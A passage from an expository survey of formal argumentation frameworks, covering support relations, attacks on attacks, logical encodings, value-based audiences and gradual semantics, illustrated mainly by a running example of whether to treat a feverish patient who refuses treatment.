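The necessary and evidential readings agree so far, but they differ if we add an argument f: the nurse has talked to the patient, who did not know where they were. Argument f is prima facie, nothing attacks it, and it supports c independently of the thermometer.

If every support link states a necessary condition, adding f cannot make c acceptable, because c then requires both d and f, and e still defeats d. This reading is plainly wrong for evidence, because it implies that a second witness makes a claim easier to defeat. On the evidential reading, the chain of support through f is enough, so c is accepted and defends the argument for treatment.

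Farid Nouioua's later version of necessary support avoids the problem by allowing a set of arguments to support an argument. Polberg explains that a link from a set to c means that c requires at least one member of the set. If the set is {d, f}, the nurse's report can replace the thermometer. The table compares the grounded extensions, again leaving out η.

| Arguments in play | Deductive | Necessary, every supporter required | Necessary, at least one required | Evidential |
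|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | {a, c} | {a, c} | {a, c} | ∅ |
| with d and e | {a, c, e} | {e} | {e} | {e} |
| with d, e and f | {a, c, e, f} | {e, f} | {a, c, e, f} | {a, c, e, f} |

The first row shows how evidential support still differs from the at-least-one version. If nobody has offered any evidence of confusion, a framework with necessary support has no requirement on record for c, so it accepts c and the machine treats the patient. With evidential support, the bare assertion that a patient is confused cannot defeat a refusal. A hospital that presumes patients competent until someone shows otherwise would want that result. However, the designer must say in advance which arguments need no support, and people may dispute that choice as much as anything else in the case.

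All these definitions make support a condition that an argument either meets or fails, so a supporter cannot simply help. In *Block Argumentation*, Arisaka, Bistarelli and Santini (2019) propose a weaker relation, in which an argument neither needs its supporter nor follows from it, but a supporter can keep an attacked argument from being rejected outright. They illustrate it with the trial over the killing of Kim Jong-nam with the nerve agent VX. Security footage showed a suspect walking quickly to a restroom to wash her hands, which supports the claim that she knew what was on them. The defence lawyer pointed out that she had first adjusted her glasses with the same hands, which attacks the claim. The support leaves the claim undecided instead of rejected, so it still prevents her account that she was acting in a prank video from being accepted. The same rule would leave c undecided if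 the patient had a fever but passed the capacity test, which is more sensible than doubting the thermometer. Other systems go further and give arguments numerical strengths.

### Abstract dialectical frameworks

Gerhard Brewka and Stefan Woltran took a different approach in 2010. Instead of adding another kind of arrow for every kind of relation, their abstract dialectical frameworks attach an acceptance condition to each node. The arrows only record which arguments bear on which, and the condition specifies how. Formally, the condition for an argument is a function that takes each subset of its parents (the arguments with an arrow to it) and returns "in" or "out". One can usually write it as a formula. For the patient, the conditions are:

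- **a**: not b
- **b**: not a and not c
- **c**: d or f
- **d**: not e
- **e** and **f**: always in

Negation represents attack, and either piece of evidence is enough to satisfy the condition for c. Since e is in, d is out. Since f is in, c is in, so b is out and a is in. Without f, the condition for c would be just "d", so c would be out and the conflict between a and b would remain.

Changing the condition for c changes the kind of support it expresses. If the condition is "d and f", both pieces of evidence are necessary. If it is "(d or f) and not g", a successful capacity test (g) overrides either of them. A single condition can also express a protocol that requires any two of three signs of confusion. Deductive support from d to c makes c necessary for d, so it belongs in the condition for d, which becomes "not e and c".

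Polberg uses decisive interpretations to compute what a cautious reasoner can accept. A partial assignment of truth values is decisive for an argument if the argument's condition has the same value however one fills in the remaining values. Knowing that f is true is decisive for c, so the doctor can accept c before anyone checks the thermometer. Knowing only that d is false is not decisive for c, because f could still be true or false.

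This flexibility makes the graph harder to build. An argument with five parents has 32 combinations of accepted parents, and its condition must specify whether the argument is accepted under each one. A hospital protocol may provide the conditions, but people in an ordinary dispute rarely state how their reasons combine, so whoever builds the graph has to decide for them.

### Circular support

Suppose the doctor, with neither a thermometer nor a nurse's report, reasons that the patient must be confused because no clear-headed person would refuse so senselessly. The doctor also reasons that the refusal is senseless because the patient is confused. Each claim supports the other, and together they would defeat almost any refusal that a doctor finds surprising.

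Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex's bipolar frameworks place no general restriction on such circles, and the deductive reading is satisfied as long as both claims are accepted or neither is. Evidential support rules the circle out, because neither claim traces back to η. Nouioua's framework also excludes it, by requiring an accepted set to be coherent. This means that each argument in the set must come last in some list of members where the first needs no support and every later one has the support it needs earlier in the list. The doctor's two claims cannot form such a list, because each needs the other's support and so neither can come first.

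This test can allow mutual support. Suppose the nurse's report also supports the claim that the patient is confused, and either supporter is enough on its own. The list can then start with the report, continue with the confusion and end with the senselessness of the refusal, and the last two may still support each other.

In an abstract dialectical framework, each of the two arguments in the circle is the other's acceptance condition, so a reasoner can satisfy the conditions by accepting both or by rejecting both. Grounded and stable semantics do not accept the pair, while other semantics may. Polberg separates the question of whether a reasoner may accept a circular argument from the question of whether it must answer an opponent who uses one. A system could forbid circles in its own position and still require a reply to the doctor's. Polberg defines semantics for the different combinations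 and finds the lack of consensus unsurprising, since there are arguments for and against each treatment. There is a strong case that a machine able to override a person's refusal should neither accept circular arguments nor have to answer them, because otherwise it could act on a claim for which nobody has independent evidence.

### Is support a basic relation?

Some researchers doubt that frameworks need a support relation, one reason being that support may reduce to attack. Boella, Gabbay and colleagues (2010) introduced deductive support in *Support in abstract argumentation*. They take no stance on whether support is useful, but show how to represent it without extending Dung's theory, including a form of support that other arguments can attack. The derived attacks also suggest that support reduces to attack, since a reasoner who has added them can delete the support links.

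Whether the reduction works depends on the semantics. *Non-flat ABA is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation* (Ulbricht, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) defines semantics for bipolar frameworks without first converting supports into attacks. It requires an acceptable set to be closed, so the set must contain everything its members support. One example framework contains only c, the capacity test g, which attacks c, and the temperature reading d, which supports c. Nothing attacks g or d, so a complete extension must contain both. It must also contain c, because d supports c, but g attacks c. This framework therefore has no complete extension. Every attack-only framework has at least one, so no translation into attacks can reproduce this result. With a mediated attack from g to d, the extension is {g}, and the doctor resolves the conflict by rejecting the thermometer reading.

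Ulbricht and colleagues wanted these definitions to provide an abstract counterpart of assumption-based argumentation, a structured system in which arguments derive conclusions from rules and assumptions, and attack an assumption by deriving its contrary. Attack-only frameworks suffice for the "flat" version, in which no rule can derive an assumption, but the non-flat version allows such rules. In their example, climate change and increased rainfall are both assumptions, and critics can dispute the second by saying that such rain is normal. A rule derives increased rainfall from climate change, so anyone who assumes climate change is also committed to increased rainfall. The translation represents this commitment as a support link from every argument that assumes climate change to the assumption about rain. It works for complete, grounded and stable semantics, among others, but to cover all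 the common semantics they had to attach premises to the abstract arguments.

Prakken, in *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments in Debates*, objects on other grounds. He accepts that people support one another's claims but thinks the support belongs inside an argument, as the step from a premise to a conclusion. In his example, John says that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Mary backs John up by saying that Nixon was a Quaker because he regularly attended a Quaker church. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex had argued that these are two arguments linked by support, because it is unnatural to say that Mary has revised John's argument.

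Now Bob replies that Nixon went to the church only to please his wife. If the support link has no logical effect, Bob's reply does not affect John's argument, and it is unclear what Mary's support contributed. If the link creates a secondary attack, Bob's reply also defeats John's argument, although John never mentioned the church and should not be held responsible for Mary's mistake. Prakken therefore starts with John's argument, Mary's argument, and a compound that infers Nixon's Quaker faith from his attendance at the church and his pacifism from that faith. Someone evaluating the debate decides whether to accept John's premise without further argument. If so, the compound and Bob's reply are both irrelevant. If not, the compound replaces John's original argument, and Bob's reply counts against it.

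This approach handles the patient example well. A doctor who already knows that the patient is confused can ignore the dispute about the thermometer. A doctor who has only the temperature chart must rely on the compound argument "high reading, so fever, so confusion, so the refusal does not count", and e attacks its first step. The doctor can therefore choose between interpretations of support by answering a question about a premise. The structure also shows why the capacity test should not discredit the thermometer. In ASPIC+, the system Prakken uses, an opponent can attack a premise, a defeasible inference or the conclusion of such an inference. The capacity test attacks the conclusion that the patient is confused and does not contradict the thermometer reading.

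One argument for support links is that someone analysing a debate often knows that one statement backs another but not which premises and rules connect them. Prakken assumes that the arguments have already been formalised, and he acknowledges that formalising them from ordinary language is far from trivial. A support link is a useful placeholder until someone has done that work, but it is a poor substitute for it in a decision like the doctor's, which depends heavily on what the link means. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) combines the approaches by building arguments out of sentences and linking them by attack and support. It specifies when a reasoner can safely ignore the supports, and its semantics include deductive support as a special case.

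### Do people see support in a debate?

Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, tested whether support is only defence, in which one argument helps another by attacking its attacker. They also tested other assumptions of the field. They wrote two five-step dialogues about flu vaccines, one on whether hospital staff need them and one on whether they are safe for children. At every step, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale or chose "don't know", and explained their ratings. They also judged whether each later statement was a reason for or against each earlier one, was related in some way they could not specify, or was unrelated.

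Polberg and Hunter recruited participants online and kept only those who passed tests of language, attention and comprehension. This left 40 responses to each of two dialogues from 69 people, 11 of whom completed both. The graphs the experimenters intended contained only attacks, so any support had to come from the participants.

Participants often marked one statement as support for another. In the first dialogue, one speaker objects to the claim that staff would benefit from a flu shot, saying that a mask is enough protection because the virus is only airborne. The other replies that it also spreads by touch. In 84% of the answers, participants marked this reply as a reason for the claim. Defence can account for that, since the reply attacks an objection to the claim. It cannot account for an example from the second dialogue, where one speaker says that the children's vaccine contains no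 mercury compounds and adds that the virus comes only with stabilisers and perhaps traces of antibiotics. Participants marked the addition as support for the original statement in 76% of the answers, although the intended graph has no chain of attacks from one to the other.

The answers were noisy, though. At the first step of the dialogue on hospital staff, 18 of the 40 participants marked the statement that flu shots would be good for staff as a reason against the claim that staff do not need them, and another 18 marked it as a reason for that claim. By the last step, only 30% identified all the intended attacks. Polberg and Hunter therefore also analysed the 16 participants in the first dialogue and 15 in the second who had recognised the intended links in at least four steps, even if they sometimes could not say what kind of links they were. In these groups, the two support figures rose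 to 98% and 89%. The selection depended only on attacks, so participants did not have to report any support to be included.

Many of the extra attacks that participants reported matched supported, secondary or mediated attacks. But participants were not asked whether they understood a support as deductive, necessary or evidential, and Polberg and Hunter knew of no study that had checked whether people draw the attacks that follow in theory from each reading. The data are therefore evidence for having some support relation, but they do not show which one.

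Polberg and Hunter also conclude that the labels In, Out and Undecided are too coarse, because most participants used at least four levels of agreement over a dialogue. They recommend modelling belief in an argument as a probability, where a value above one half counts as believing it. The evidence from agreement levels is weaker, because people who receive a seven-point scale will tend to use it, and a doctor who is 70% convinced must still either treat or not. Participants' explanations are more informative. One participant agreed both that hospital staff do not need flu shots and that shots would be good for them, explaining that staff should not be required to have the shots but would benefit if they chose to. Polberg and Hunter had treated these statements as conflicting, but the participant was separating an obligation from a recommendation.

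A further difficulty arises when a group has to agree on one graph but its members disagree about the links. Chen (2021), in *Collective Argumentation*, considers five arguments, here numbered 1 to 5, where everyone accepts that 4 attacks 5. The possible supports are from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. Three people each accept a different two of these, so every support has a majority. Each person rejects one link in the chain from 1 to 4, so for each of them 1 and 5 are compatible. The majority's graph contains the whole chain, which gives 1 a supported attack on 5 that none of the three would recognise. Requiring unanimity prevents such conflicts, but it also lets a single person remove any support by rejecting it.

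## Attacks and supports aimed at other relations

People often accept a consideration but deny that it counts in the case at hand. Someone who made a promise under threat may admit making it but deny that it binds. Similarly, a doctor who treats the confused patient need not dispute that the patient refused. Dung's framework cannot represent this position, because it allows an argument to be answered only by defeating it.

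So far, argument b has been "do not treat, because the patient refuses", which combines a fact and a conclusion. Here, b is only the fact that the patient refuses. It attacks a, the argument for treating (attack R1). Argument a does not attack b, since the benefits of treatment are no reason to doubt that the patient refused. Argument c, that fever has left the patient confused, attacks R1 (attack R2). Nothing attacks b, c or R2, so all three stand. R2 disables R1, so a has no effective attacker, and the doctor accepts a, b and c together.

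If c attacked b instead, the doctor would still treat, but would have to reject b. Because b is now a plain fact, rejecting it means denying that the patient refused, and the family knows the patient did. Conclusions that depend on b would also disappear, such as a duty to explain to the patient afterwards why the staff overrode the refusal.

Structured argumentation reaches the same result differently. It treats "the patient refuses" as a premise, and c undercuts the inference from that premise to "do not treat", so the premise is unaffected. Abstract arguments contain no inferences, so the attack R1 plays that role.

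*Valid Attacks in Argumentation Frameworks with Recursive Attacks* (Cayrol, Fandinno and colleagues, 2017) gives a legal example with the same graph. A lawyer says that the defendant did not intend to kill. The prosecutor replies that the defendant threw a sharp knife at the victim, and the lawyer answers that the defendant habitually threw the knife at his wife's foot when drunk. The habit makes the throw poor evidence of an intention to kill, but does not cast doubt on the throw itself. Formally, all three arguments stand, including the lawyer's claim that the defendant did not intend to kill, for which nobody has offered direct evidence. A criminal court that presumes innocence can accept that claim by default, but other institutions may need a different default.

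### Preferences that disable attacks

Preferences between arguments were an early reason for allowing attacks on attacks. In *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, Modgil observes that preferences are often uncertain and conflicting, and so open to argument themselves. Modgil's extended frameworks add a set of pairs (x, (y, z)) to Dung's arguments and attacks, where x attacks y's attack on z. An attack succeeds relative to a set of arguments S only if no member of S attacks it.

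Suppose a competent patient refuses treatment. Argument a is for treating the patient, argument k is for respecting the refusal, and they attack each other. Argument v, "autonomy outranks welfare", attacks a's attack on k. Nothing attacks v, so a cautious reasoner accepts it first. Relative to {v}, a's attack on k fails and k's attack on a succeeds, so the grounded extension is {v, k} and the doctor does not treat the patient.

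Someone may object with w, "in an emergency, welfare outranks autonomy", which attacks k's attack on a. Modgil requires v and w to attack each other because they express opposite preferences. The grounded extension is then empty, and the preferred extensions are {v, k} and {w, a}. A further argument u, that the law gives competent adults the final decision even in emergencies, can attack w's attack on v, and the reasoner again accepts k. A programmer could have reached the same decision by deleting a's attack on k from the start, but then nobody could have contested the ranking. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon use extended frameworks for such disputes about how to order values.

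Modgil's version has a flaw when an argument attacks an attack on itself. Suppose a hospital directive forbids staff to tell a family the diagnosis, and adds that a patient's request does not count against the directive. The patient has asked the staff to tell the family. The directive attacks the argument for telling them, the request attacks the directive, and the directive attacks the request's attack. The grounded extension is supposed to be the most cautious position. Modgil's contains the request and the argument for telling the family, even though one of the two preferred extensions contains the directive instead of that argument. *AFRA* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) defines attacks on attacks differently, and its grounded extension for this graph contains only the request.

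### Attacks at any depth

In Modgil's frameworks, an argument can attack an attack only if that attack is between two arguments. Baroni and colleagues remove this limit and show why with the example of Bob, who is choosing between last-minute holidays in Gstaad and Cuba. The two offers attack each other. Bob likes skiing, and this preference attacks Cuba's attack on Gstaad. Then he learns that Gstaad has had no snow for a month, which suggests that skiing there is impossible. This argument attacks the preference's attack, because both offers still stand and Bob still likes skiing. Finally, he learns that Gstaad has artificial snow. This attacks the argument that skiing is impossible, so the preference takes effect again and Bob goes to Gstaad.

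A preference about values can lose its effect in the same way. Someone who thinks that autonomy outranks welfare may add that the ranking doesn't apply to a patient too confused to make an autonomous choice. This person still accepts the ranking, so a graph in which c attacked v would misrepresent their view.

Baroni and colleagues include attacks as well as arguments in an extension. An attack directly defeats its target, and indirectly defeats every attack that starts from its target. Suppose that the patient is competent, so c and R2 drop out of the graph, and that the nurse misheard and there was no refusal. Then b is defeated, and so is R1, because it starts from b. Cayrol and colleagues treat whether an argument is accepted and whether an attack is in force as separate questions. They replace the extension with a pair, the accepted arguments and the attacks in force. An attack defeats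 its target only if it is in force and its source is accepted. For the confused patient, the only complete position is ({a, b, c}, {R2}). For the competent patient who never refused, b is defeated but R1 remains in force, since a refusal would have counted against treatment.

Cayrol and colleagues prove that complete, preferred and stable semantics accept the same arguments under both definitions. The choice affects only the status of the attacks, which matters if a machine has to explain what would have changed its decision. Cayrol and colleagues' definition is closer to Dung's in one respect, because if x attacks y, Baroni and colleagues count {x, y} as conflict-free when the set does not contain the attack.

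Naming attacks also lets one argument attack another in two separate ways. A patient's refusal (b) may count against treatment (a) because it expresses the patient's will, and also because restraining a frightened person causes suffering. The patient's confusion disables the first attack but not the second, so the refusal still counts against treatment. If the graph had only one arrow from b to a, disabling it would wrongly discard both reasons.

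### Attacks on supports

Supports can also be targets, and the interpretation of support matters even more here. In the thermometer example, e, "the thermometer is faulty", has so far attacked d, "the thermometer shows a high temperature". It would be more accurate for e to attack the support from d to c, because a faulty thermometer can still show a high temperature, but the fault means that the reading is no evidence of confusion.

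If the support is evidential, this attack breaks the chain of evidence for c, as it should. If the support is necessary, c can be accepted only if d is, and disabling the link cancels that requirement. The faulty thermometer would then leave c accepted with no evidence. Necessary support is better suited to rules. For example, a hospital may require a second doctor's confirmation before anyone overrides a refusal. An emergency may suspend that requirement, and the doctor can then proceed without the confirmation.

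Researchers have built recursive frameworks for each reading of support. *Structure-Based Semantics of Argumentation Frameworks with Higher-Order Attacks and Supports* uses necessary supports and turns each extension into a triple of arguments, attacks and supports. Deductive support needs its own definitions in recursive frameworks. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cyclic Supports in Recursive Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* that reversing the arrows no longer converts deductive support into necessary support when an arrow may point at another arrow. The reversed arrow would start from another arrow, and these frameworks allow only arguments as sources.

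### Encoding a recursive framework in logic

A logical encoding translates the graph into formulas whose solutions are the acceptable positions. In 2020, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex published an encoding in first-order logic for recursive frameworks with evidential supports. First-order logic allows a general rule to cover every attack in the graph. For example, an attack that is in force and starts from an accepted argument defeats its target. The original version excluded circular supports, and *Handling Support Cycles in the Logical Encoding of Argumentation Frameworks* improves the encoding to handle them.

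In December 2025, Tang (2025), in *Encoding higher-order argumentation frameworks with supports to propositional logic systems*, proposed an encoding without quantifiers, for necessary supports. It has one variable for each argument, attack and support, and one formula for each variable. If an element x has attackers y, each through an attack r, and supporters z, each through a support t, its formula is:

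x ↔ [not (r and y), for every attack on x] and [not (t and not z), for every support of x]

An element x is true exactly when no attack in force against it comes from an accepted source and every requirement in force on it is met. An element that nothing attacks or supports is therefore true.

The hospital's confirmation rule shows how the formulas work together. Keep a, b, c, R1 and R2, and add three arguments:

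- **m**: A second doctor has confirmed the confusion.
- **n**: No second doctor is in the building.
- **h**: The patient will die unless treatment starts immediately.

Under the hospital's rule, confusion can override a refusal only after confirmation. Support R3 therefore runs from m to R2, not to c, because the patient may well be confused before anyone confirms it. Attack R4 runs from n to m, and attack R5 from h to R3. Nothing targets b, c, n, h, R4 or R5, so they are true whenever they are in the graph. The other values follow from top to bottom.

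| Element | True exactly when | Without h and R5 | With h and R5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m: confirmation | not (R4 and n) | false | false |
| R3: the requirement | not (R5 and h) | true | false |
| R2: confusion disables R1 | not (R3 and not m) | false | true |
| R1: refusal counts against treating | not (R2 and c) | true | false |
| a: treat | not (R1 and b) | false | true |

Without the emergency, the requirement is in force and nobody has met it, so the refusal prevents treatment. In the emergency, the requirement lapses and the doctor treats the patient. The patient's refusal and confusion are accepted in both cases, and the machine can trace the changed decision to R3.

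Tang also lets an attack or support be the source of another attack or support. For instance, R1, the refusal's attack on treatment, could attack the claim that the doctor need not consult anyone. This attack would start from R1 rather than from the refusal, because a refusal that did not count against treatment would create no need for consultation.

### Three values and degrees

With only true and false, the formulas have no solution for some graphs, such as a single argument that attacks itself. Tang adds a third value, ½, for Undecided, and uses Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic. In this logic, "not x" has the value 1 − x, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "if and only if" has the value 1 exactly when both sides are equal. Tang proves that the solutions are exactly the complete labellings. Tang defines these by a local rule that fixes each element's label from its neighbours'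 labels. For two arguments that attack each other, the solutions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), the same three complete positions as in Dung's theory.

The fuzzy versions allow any value from 0 to 1 and replace "and" with one of several numerical operations, such as the minimum (Gödel's) or the product. The formulas become a system of equations, and Tang proves that a solution always exists if the operations for "and" and "not" are continuous.

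The minimum and the product give different results when three rival plans for the patient each attack the other two. If all three plans have the same value x, the minimum gives x = 1 − x, so x is ½, while the product gives x = (1 − x)², so x is about 0.38. With only two rival plans, both operations give each plan ½. Adding a third rival therefore lowers each plan's value under the product but not under the minimum.

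Tang also proves how these degrees relate to the three labels:

- If "and" never turns two positive values into 0, replacing every intermediate value with ½ converts any fuzzy solution into a complete labelling. The minimum and the product both qualify.
- If "½ and ½" is ½ and "not x" is 1 − x, every complete labelling is already a fuzzy solution. The minimum qualifies, but the product gives ¼.

The minimum therefore matches the three-valued semantics exactly if the intermediate values are rounded. With the product, some complete labellings have no fuzzy counterpart in which every undecided element has the value ½, as in the example of the three rival plans.

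These degrees do not measure strength of evidence. An argument that nothing attacks or supports always has the value 1, so a doctor cannot enter a 70% confidence that the patient is confused. In a graph without cycles, every value is 0 or 1. Intermediate values come from unresolved cycles. If two arguments attack each other, for example, any pair of values that sum to 1 satisfies the equations. Tang lists weighted relations and tests of the encoding on actual solvers as future work.

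### Circular support as a logic program

Formulas and rules handle circular supports differently. In the example from the previous section, a doctor infers confusion from the senselessness of the refusal, and the senselessness from the confusion. In Tang's encoding, each claim is true exactly when the other is, so both can be true, both false or both undecided. Tang argues that acceptance should remain possible because a claim in a circle may well be justified.

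Alfano and colleagues reject such claims outright. They translate the framework into a logic program, which has one rule for each argument, attack and support. For necessary supports, and with attacks treated as Cayrol and colleagues treat them, the rule for X is:

X ← (not r or not y), for every attack on X, and (not t or z), for every support of X

The right-hand side is logically equivalent to the one in Tang's formula. The arrow changes the result, because a program accepts only what its rules can derive step by step. It can derive neither claim from "confused if senseless" and "senseless if confused", so both are false.

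The solutions are partial stable models. To test a proposed assignment of true, false and undecided, one replaces each negated element in the rules with its proposed value and computes the smallest model of the resulting rules. The assignment is a partial stable model if it matches that smallest model. Alfano and colleagues prove that these models coincide with the complete extensions of every recursive framework they consider, with or without cycles.

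Their semantics keeps the doctor from using circular reasoning to override a patient, but it also rejects some claims that have independent evidence. Suppose the nurse's report also supports the claim of confusion. The semantics still rejects the claim because it lies on a circle of supports. Adding a redundant argument to a sound case can therefore make the case fail. An attack that disables one of the supports in the circle removes the problem, but someone has to notice the circle and have a reason for the attack.

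Mutual requirements raise a similar doubt. In Alfano and colleagues' restaurant example, a menu may include white wine only if it includes fish. When they add the converse requirement, every menu with fish or white wine is excluded, and the remaining preferred menus have meat and red wine, even though fish with white wine would meet both requirements. This exclusion makes sense if a support is a justification, because two claims cannot justify each other without independent support. It makes much less sense if two parties have each agreed to act only if the other does. The choice between the two treatments should therefore depend on whether the norms being encoded involve mutual justification or mutual conditional agreement.

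### Flattening and its costs

Baroni and colleagues acknowledge that recursion adds no expressive power in the technical sense. They translate a recursive framework into one of Dung's by turning every argument and every attack into a node. The attacks between these nodes are the direct and indirect defeats, and the extensions match one to one under all the semantics they consider. Software from TU Wien performs this translation automatically, so a solver for ordinary frameworks can process the result. Alfano and colleagues show that recursive frameworks with supports can also be translated in polynomial time, and that deciding whether an argument is acceptable belongs to the same complexity classes as in Dung's theory.

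In the confused patient example, the translation turns the graph with a, b, c, R1 and R2 into five nodes with two arrows, from R2 to R1 and from R1 to a. The grounded extension is {a, b, c, R2}, which is correct. But b and c now have no arrows, so the translation loses the connection from the refusal and the confusion to the decision. If someone later argues that the nurse misheard the refusal, the new attack needs an arrow to b and another to R1. Only the original graph shows why the second arrow is needed, because it records that R1 starts from b.

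Another translation, developed for reasoning about coalitions, keeps the connection by adding a node for the non-acceptance of each argument. The refusal attacks "the refusal does not stand", which attacks R1, which attacks the argument for treatment. This translation expands Bob's holiday dilemma from five arguments and five attacks to fifteen nodes and fifteen arrows. Alfano and colleagues object that such additions obscure what the original arguments and relations meant, and that a program derived from the flattened graph is longer and harder to follow than one derived directly. They present this comparison as their opinion and do not test it on readers.

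A modeller can also avoid recursion by redrawing the arguments. A reviewer of Baroni and colleagues' paper suggested deriving a specific preference for Gstaad from Bob's general liking for skiing and letting the weather report attack that preference. Baroni and colleagues accept this as a legitimate modelling choice and claim only that recursion represents some patterns of reasoning more naturally. To redraw the arguments, the modeller must foresee which step someone will dispute and give it a node in advance. In a recursive graph, every relation is already open to challenge. This suits moral disputes, where people often agree on a fact but disagree about whether it matters. A machine can keep the recursive graph for its explanations and pass the flattened one to the solver.

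## Ranking values and weighing reasons

A doctor who thinks autonomy outranks welfare can state this as an argument that attacks another attack. An older method labels each argument with the value it promotes and lets each person rank the values. It suits disputes in which both sides accept the same reasons but differ over which matter more. In a debate about taxes, for instance, one side wants to raise them to promote equality and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides may agree about the effects of each policy and value both equality and enterprise.

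### Values and audiences

Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* models such debates by adding values and audiences to Dung's arguments and attacks. Each argument promotes one value. An audience is a person or group that ranks the values in a particular order. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that whether an argument is acceptable depends partly on its audience.

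An attack by x on y fails for an audience that ranks y's value above x's. Otherwise it succeeds, and x defeats y for that audience. An attack therefore succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or if the audience has no preference between their values. To find out what an audience accepts, one deletes the attacks that fail and applies Dung's semantics to the framework that remains.

In the patient example, argument b in its original form is "do not treat, because the patient refuses". It promotes autonomy, while a, the argument for treatment, promotes welfare, and the two attack each other. If the patient is competent, an audience that ranks welfare above autonomy disregards b's attack and accepts a, while an audience with the opposite ranking accepts b. Either ranking settles the choice between a and b, which Dung's framework left open.

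A further argument c, that fever has left the patient confused, attacks b. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first, since rejecting a fact because one prefers something else is wishful thinking. Argument c therefore defeats b for both audiences. Nothing else attacks a, so both accept a and c.

The facts may also be in dispute. Suppose that c and g (the successful capacity test) attack each other. Both arguments are factual, so both attacks succeed and each audience has two preferred extensions.

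| Case | Audience that ranks welfare higher | Audience that ranks autonomy higher |
|---|---|---|
| Competent patient (a, b) | {a} | {b} |
| Confused patient (a, b, c) | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| Confusion in dispute (a, b, c, g) | {a, c} or {a, g} | {a, c} or {b, g} |

The two audiences still disagree about treatment when they agree that the patient is competent, but both favor treatment when they agree that the patient is confused. If the confusion is in dispute, only the audience that ranks welfare lower needs to know more, because the other would treat the patient either way. A hospital can use this to tell whether another examination might change anyone's mind or whether it needs a procedure for choosing between values.

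In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain the difference using the philosopher John Searle's notion of direction of fit. Beliefs have to fit the world, and there is only one world, so a question of fact has a right answer. When people act, they try to make the world fit their desires. Many futures are possible, and rational people with perfect information can still prefer different ones.

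However, c combines a factual claim, that the patient is confused, with a norm, that a confused refusal does not count. If a programmer labels the whole argument as fact, nobody can challenge the norm by appealing to a value. Argument c might instead promote autonomy, because a confused refusal does not express the patient's own choice. The two audiences would then still agree, since b promotes autonomy too. But if c promoted welfare, the audience that ranks autonomy higher would disregard it and leave the patient untreated.

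Some arguments are also hard to assign to a single value. A patient's refusal, for example, can count against treatment both because it expresses the patient's will and because restraint causes suffering. Bench-Capon's framework has to split this refusal into two arguments, while *Preference based argumentation: arguments supporting multiple values* lets one argument promote several values.

### Agreeing for different reasons

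Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it belongs to every preferred extension of every audience, and subjectively acceptable if it belongs to at least one preferred extension of at least one audience. For the confused patient, a is objectively acceptable and no audience accepts b. For the competent patient, both are only subjectively acceptable. An objectively acceptable argument may still be a bad one, because "objectively" means only that the argument is acceptable in this particular graph under every ranking of the values.

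People can accept the same argument for different reasons, as in a legal example that Bench-Capon takes from Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before falling into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of her insulin.

- **H1** (life): Hal was justified, because people may use others' property to save their own lives.
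- **H2** (property): Taking the insulin infringed Carla's property rights.
- **H3** (property): Hal does not infringe Carla's rights if he compensates her.
- **H4** (life): Hal need not pay, because he could have taken the insulin even if he had been too poor to pay, and nobody should die of poverty.

H2 attacks H1, H3 attacks H2, and H4 attacks H3. For an audience that ranks property above life, H4's attack fails and H3 defeats H2, so the audience accepts H1, H3 and H4. For an audience that ranks life above property, H4 defeats H3. H2 then stands, but its attack on H1 fails, so the audience accepts H1, H2 and H4. Both audiences think Hal was justified, but only the first requires compensation. Without values, H4 would defeat H3, and H2 would then defeat H1.

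The audience that ranks life highest accepts both that Hal infringed Carla's rights and that he was justified in doing so. So Hal still has something to regret, as value pluralists would expect.

A new objection, that Hal endangered Carla's life, changes the result. It promotes life, so it defeats H1 for the audience that ranks life first. The other audience can answer it with H3, since Bench-Capon supposes that proper compensation would remove the danger. The argument that Hal may save his own life is then acceptable only to people who rank life below property. The fact that Carla had plenty of insulin defeats the objection for everyone, which removes this odd result. If nobody knows how much she had, a determined opponent can assume she had too little. Bench-Capon therefore recommends settling the facts before trying to persuade anyone about values.

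Rankings also simplify the choice of semantics. If an audience ranks all the values and no cycle of attacks stays within one value, every cycle contains an attack on an argument with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Bench-Capon proves that such an audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is also its grounded extension and is easy to compute. Finding out what all audiences accept is harder, since ten values have 3,628,800 possible rankings. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding whether some audience accepts an argument is NP-complete, and deciding whether every audience does is coNP-complete.

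### Strength as a number

A ranking of values does not reflect how much is at stake. An audience that ranks autonomy above welfare gives the same answer whether a patient refuses a vitamin pill or a life-saving operation. Several lower-ranked reasons also cannot combine to outweigh a higher-ranked one.

A quantitative bipolar framework has arguments, attacks, supports and a function β that gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The base score is the argument's strength before accounting for its attackers and supporters. A gradual semantics is a rule for calculating the argument's final strength. An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score, so a doctor can enter 70% confidence that the patient is confused. The fuzzy encodings of recursive frameworks do not allow this.

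One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, introduced it for decision support, and Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, adapted it to bipolar frameworks. For an argument x, let A be the combined strength of its attackers and S that of its supporters:

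- A = 1 − the product of (1 − strength) over all attackers of x
- S = 1 − the product of (1 − strength) over all supporters of x
- If A ≥ S, the final strength of x is β(x) × (1 − (A − S)).
- If S > A, the final strength of x is β(x) + (1 − β(x)) × (S − A).

A is 0 if there are no attackers, and S is 0 if there are no supporters. In a graph without cycles, one starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the claim in question.

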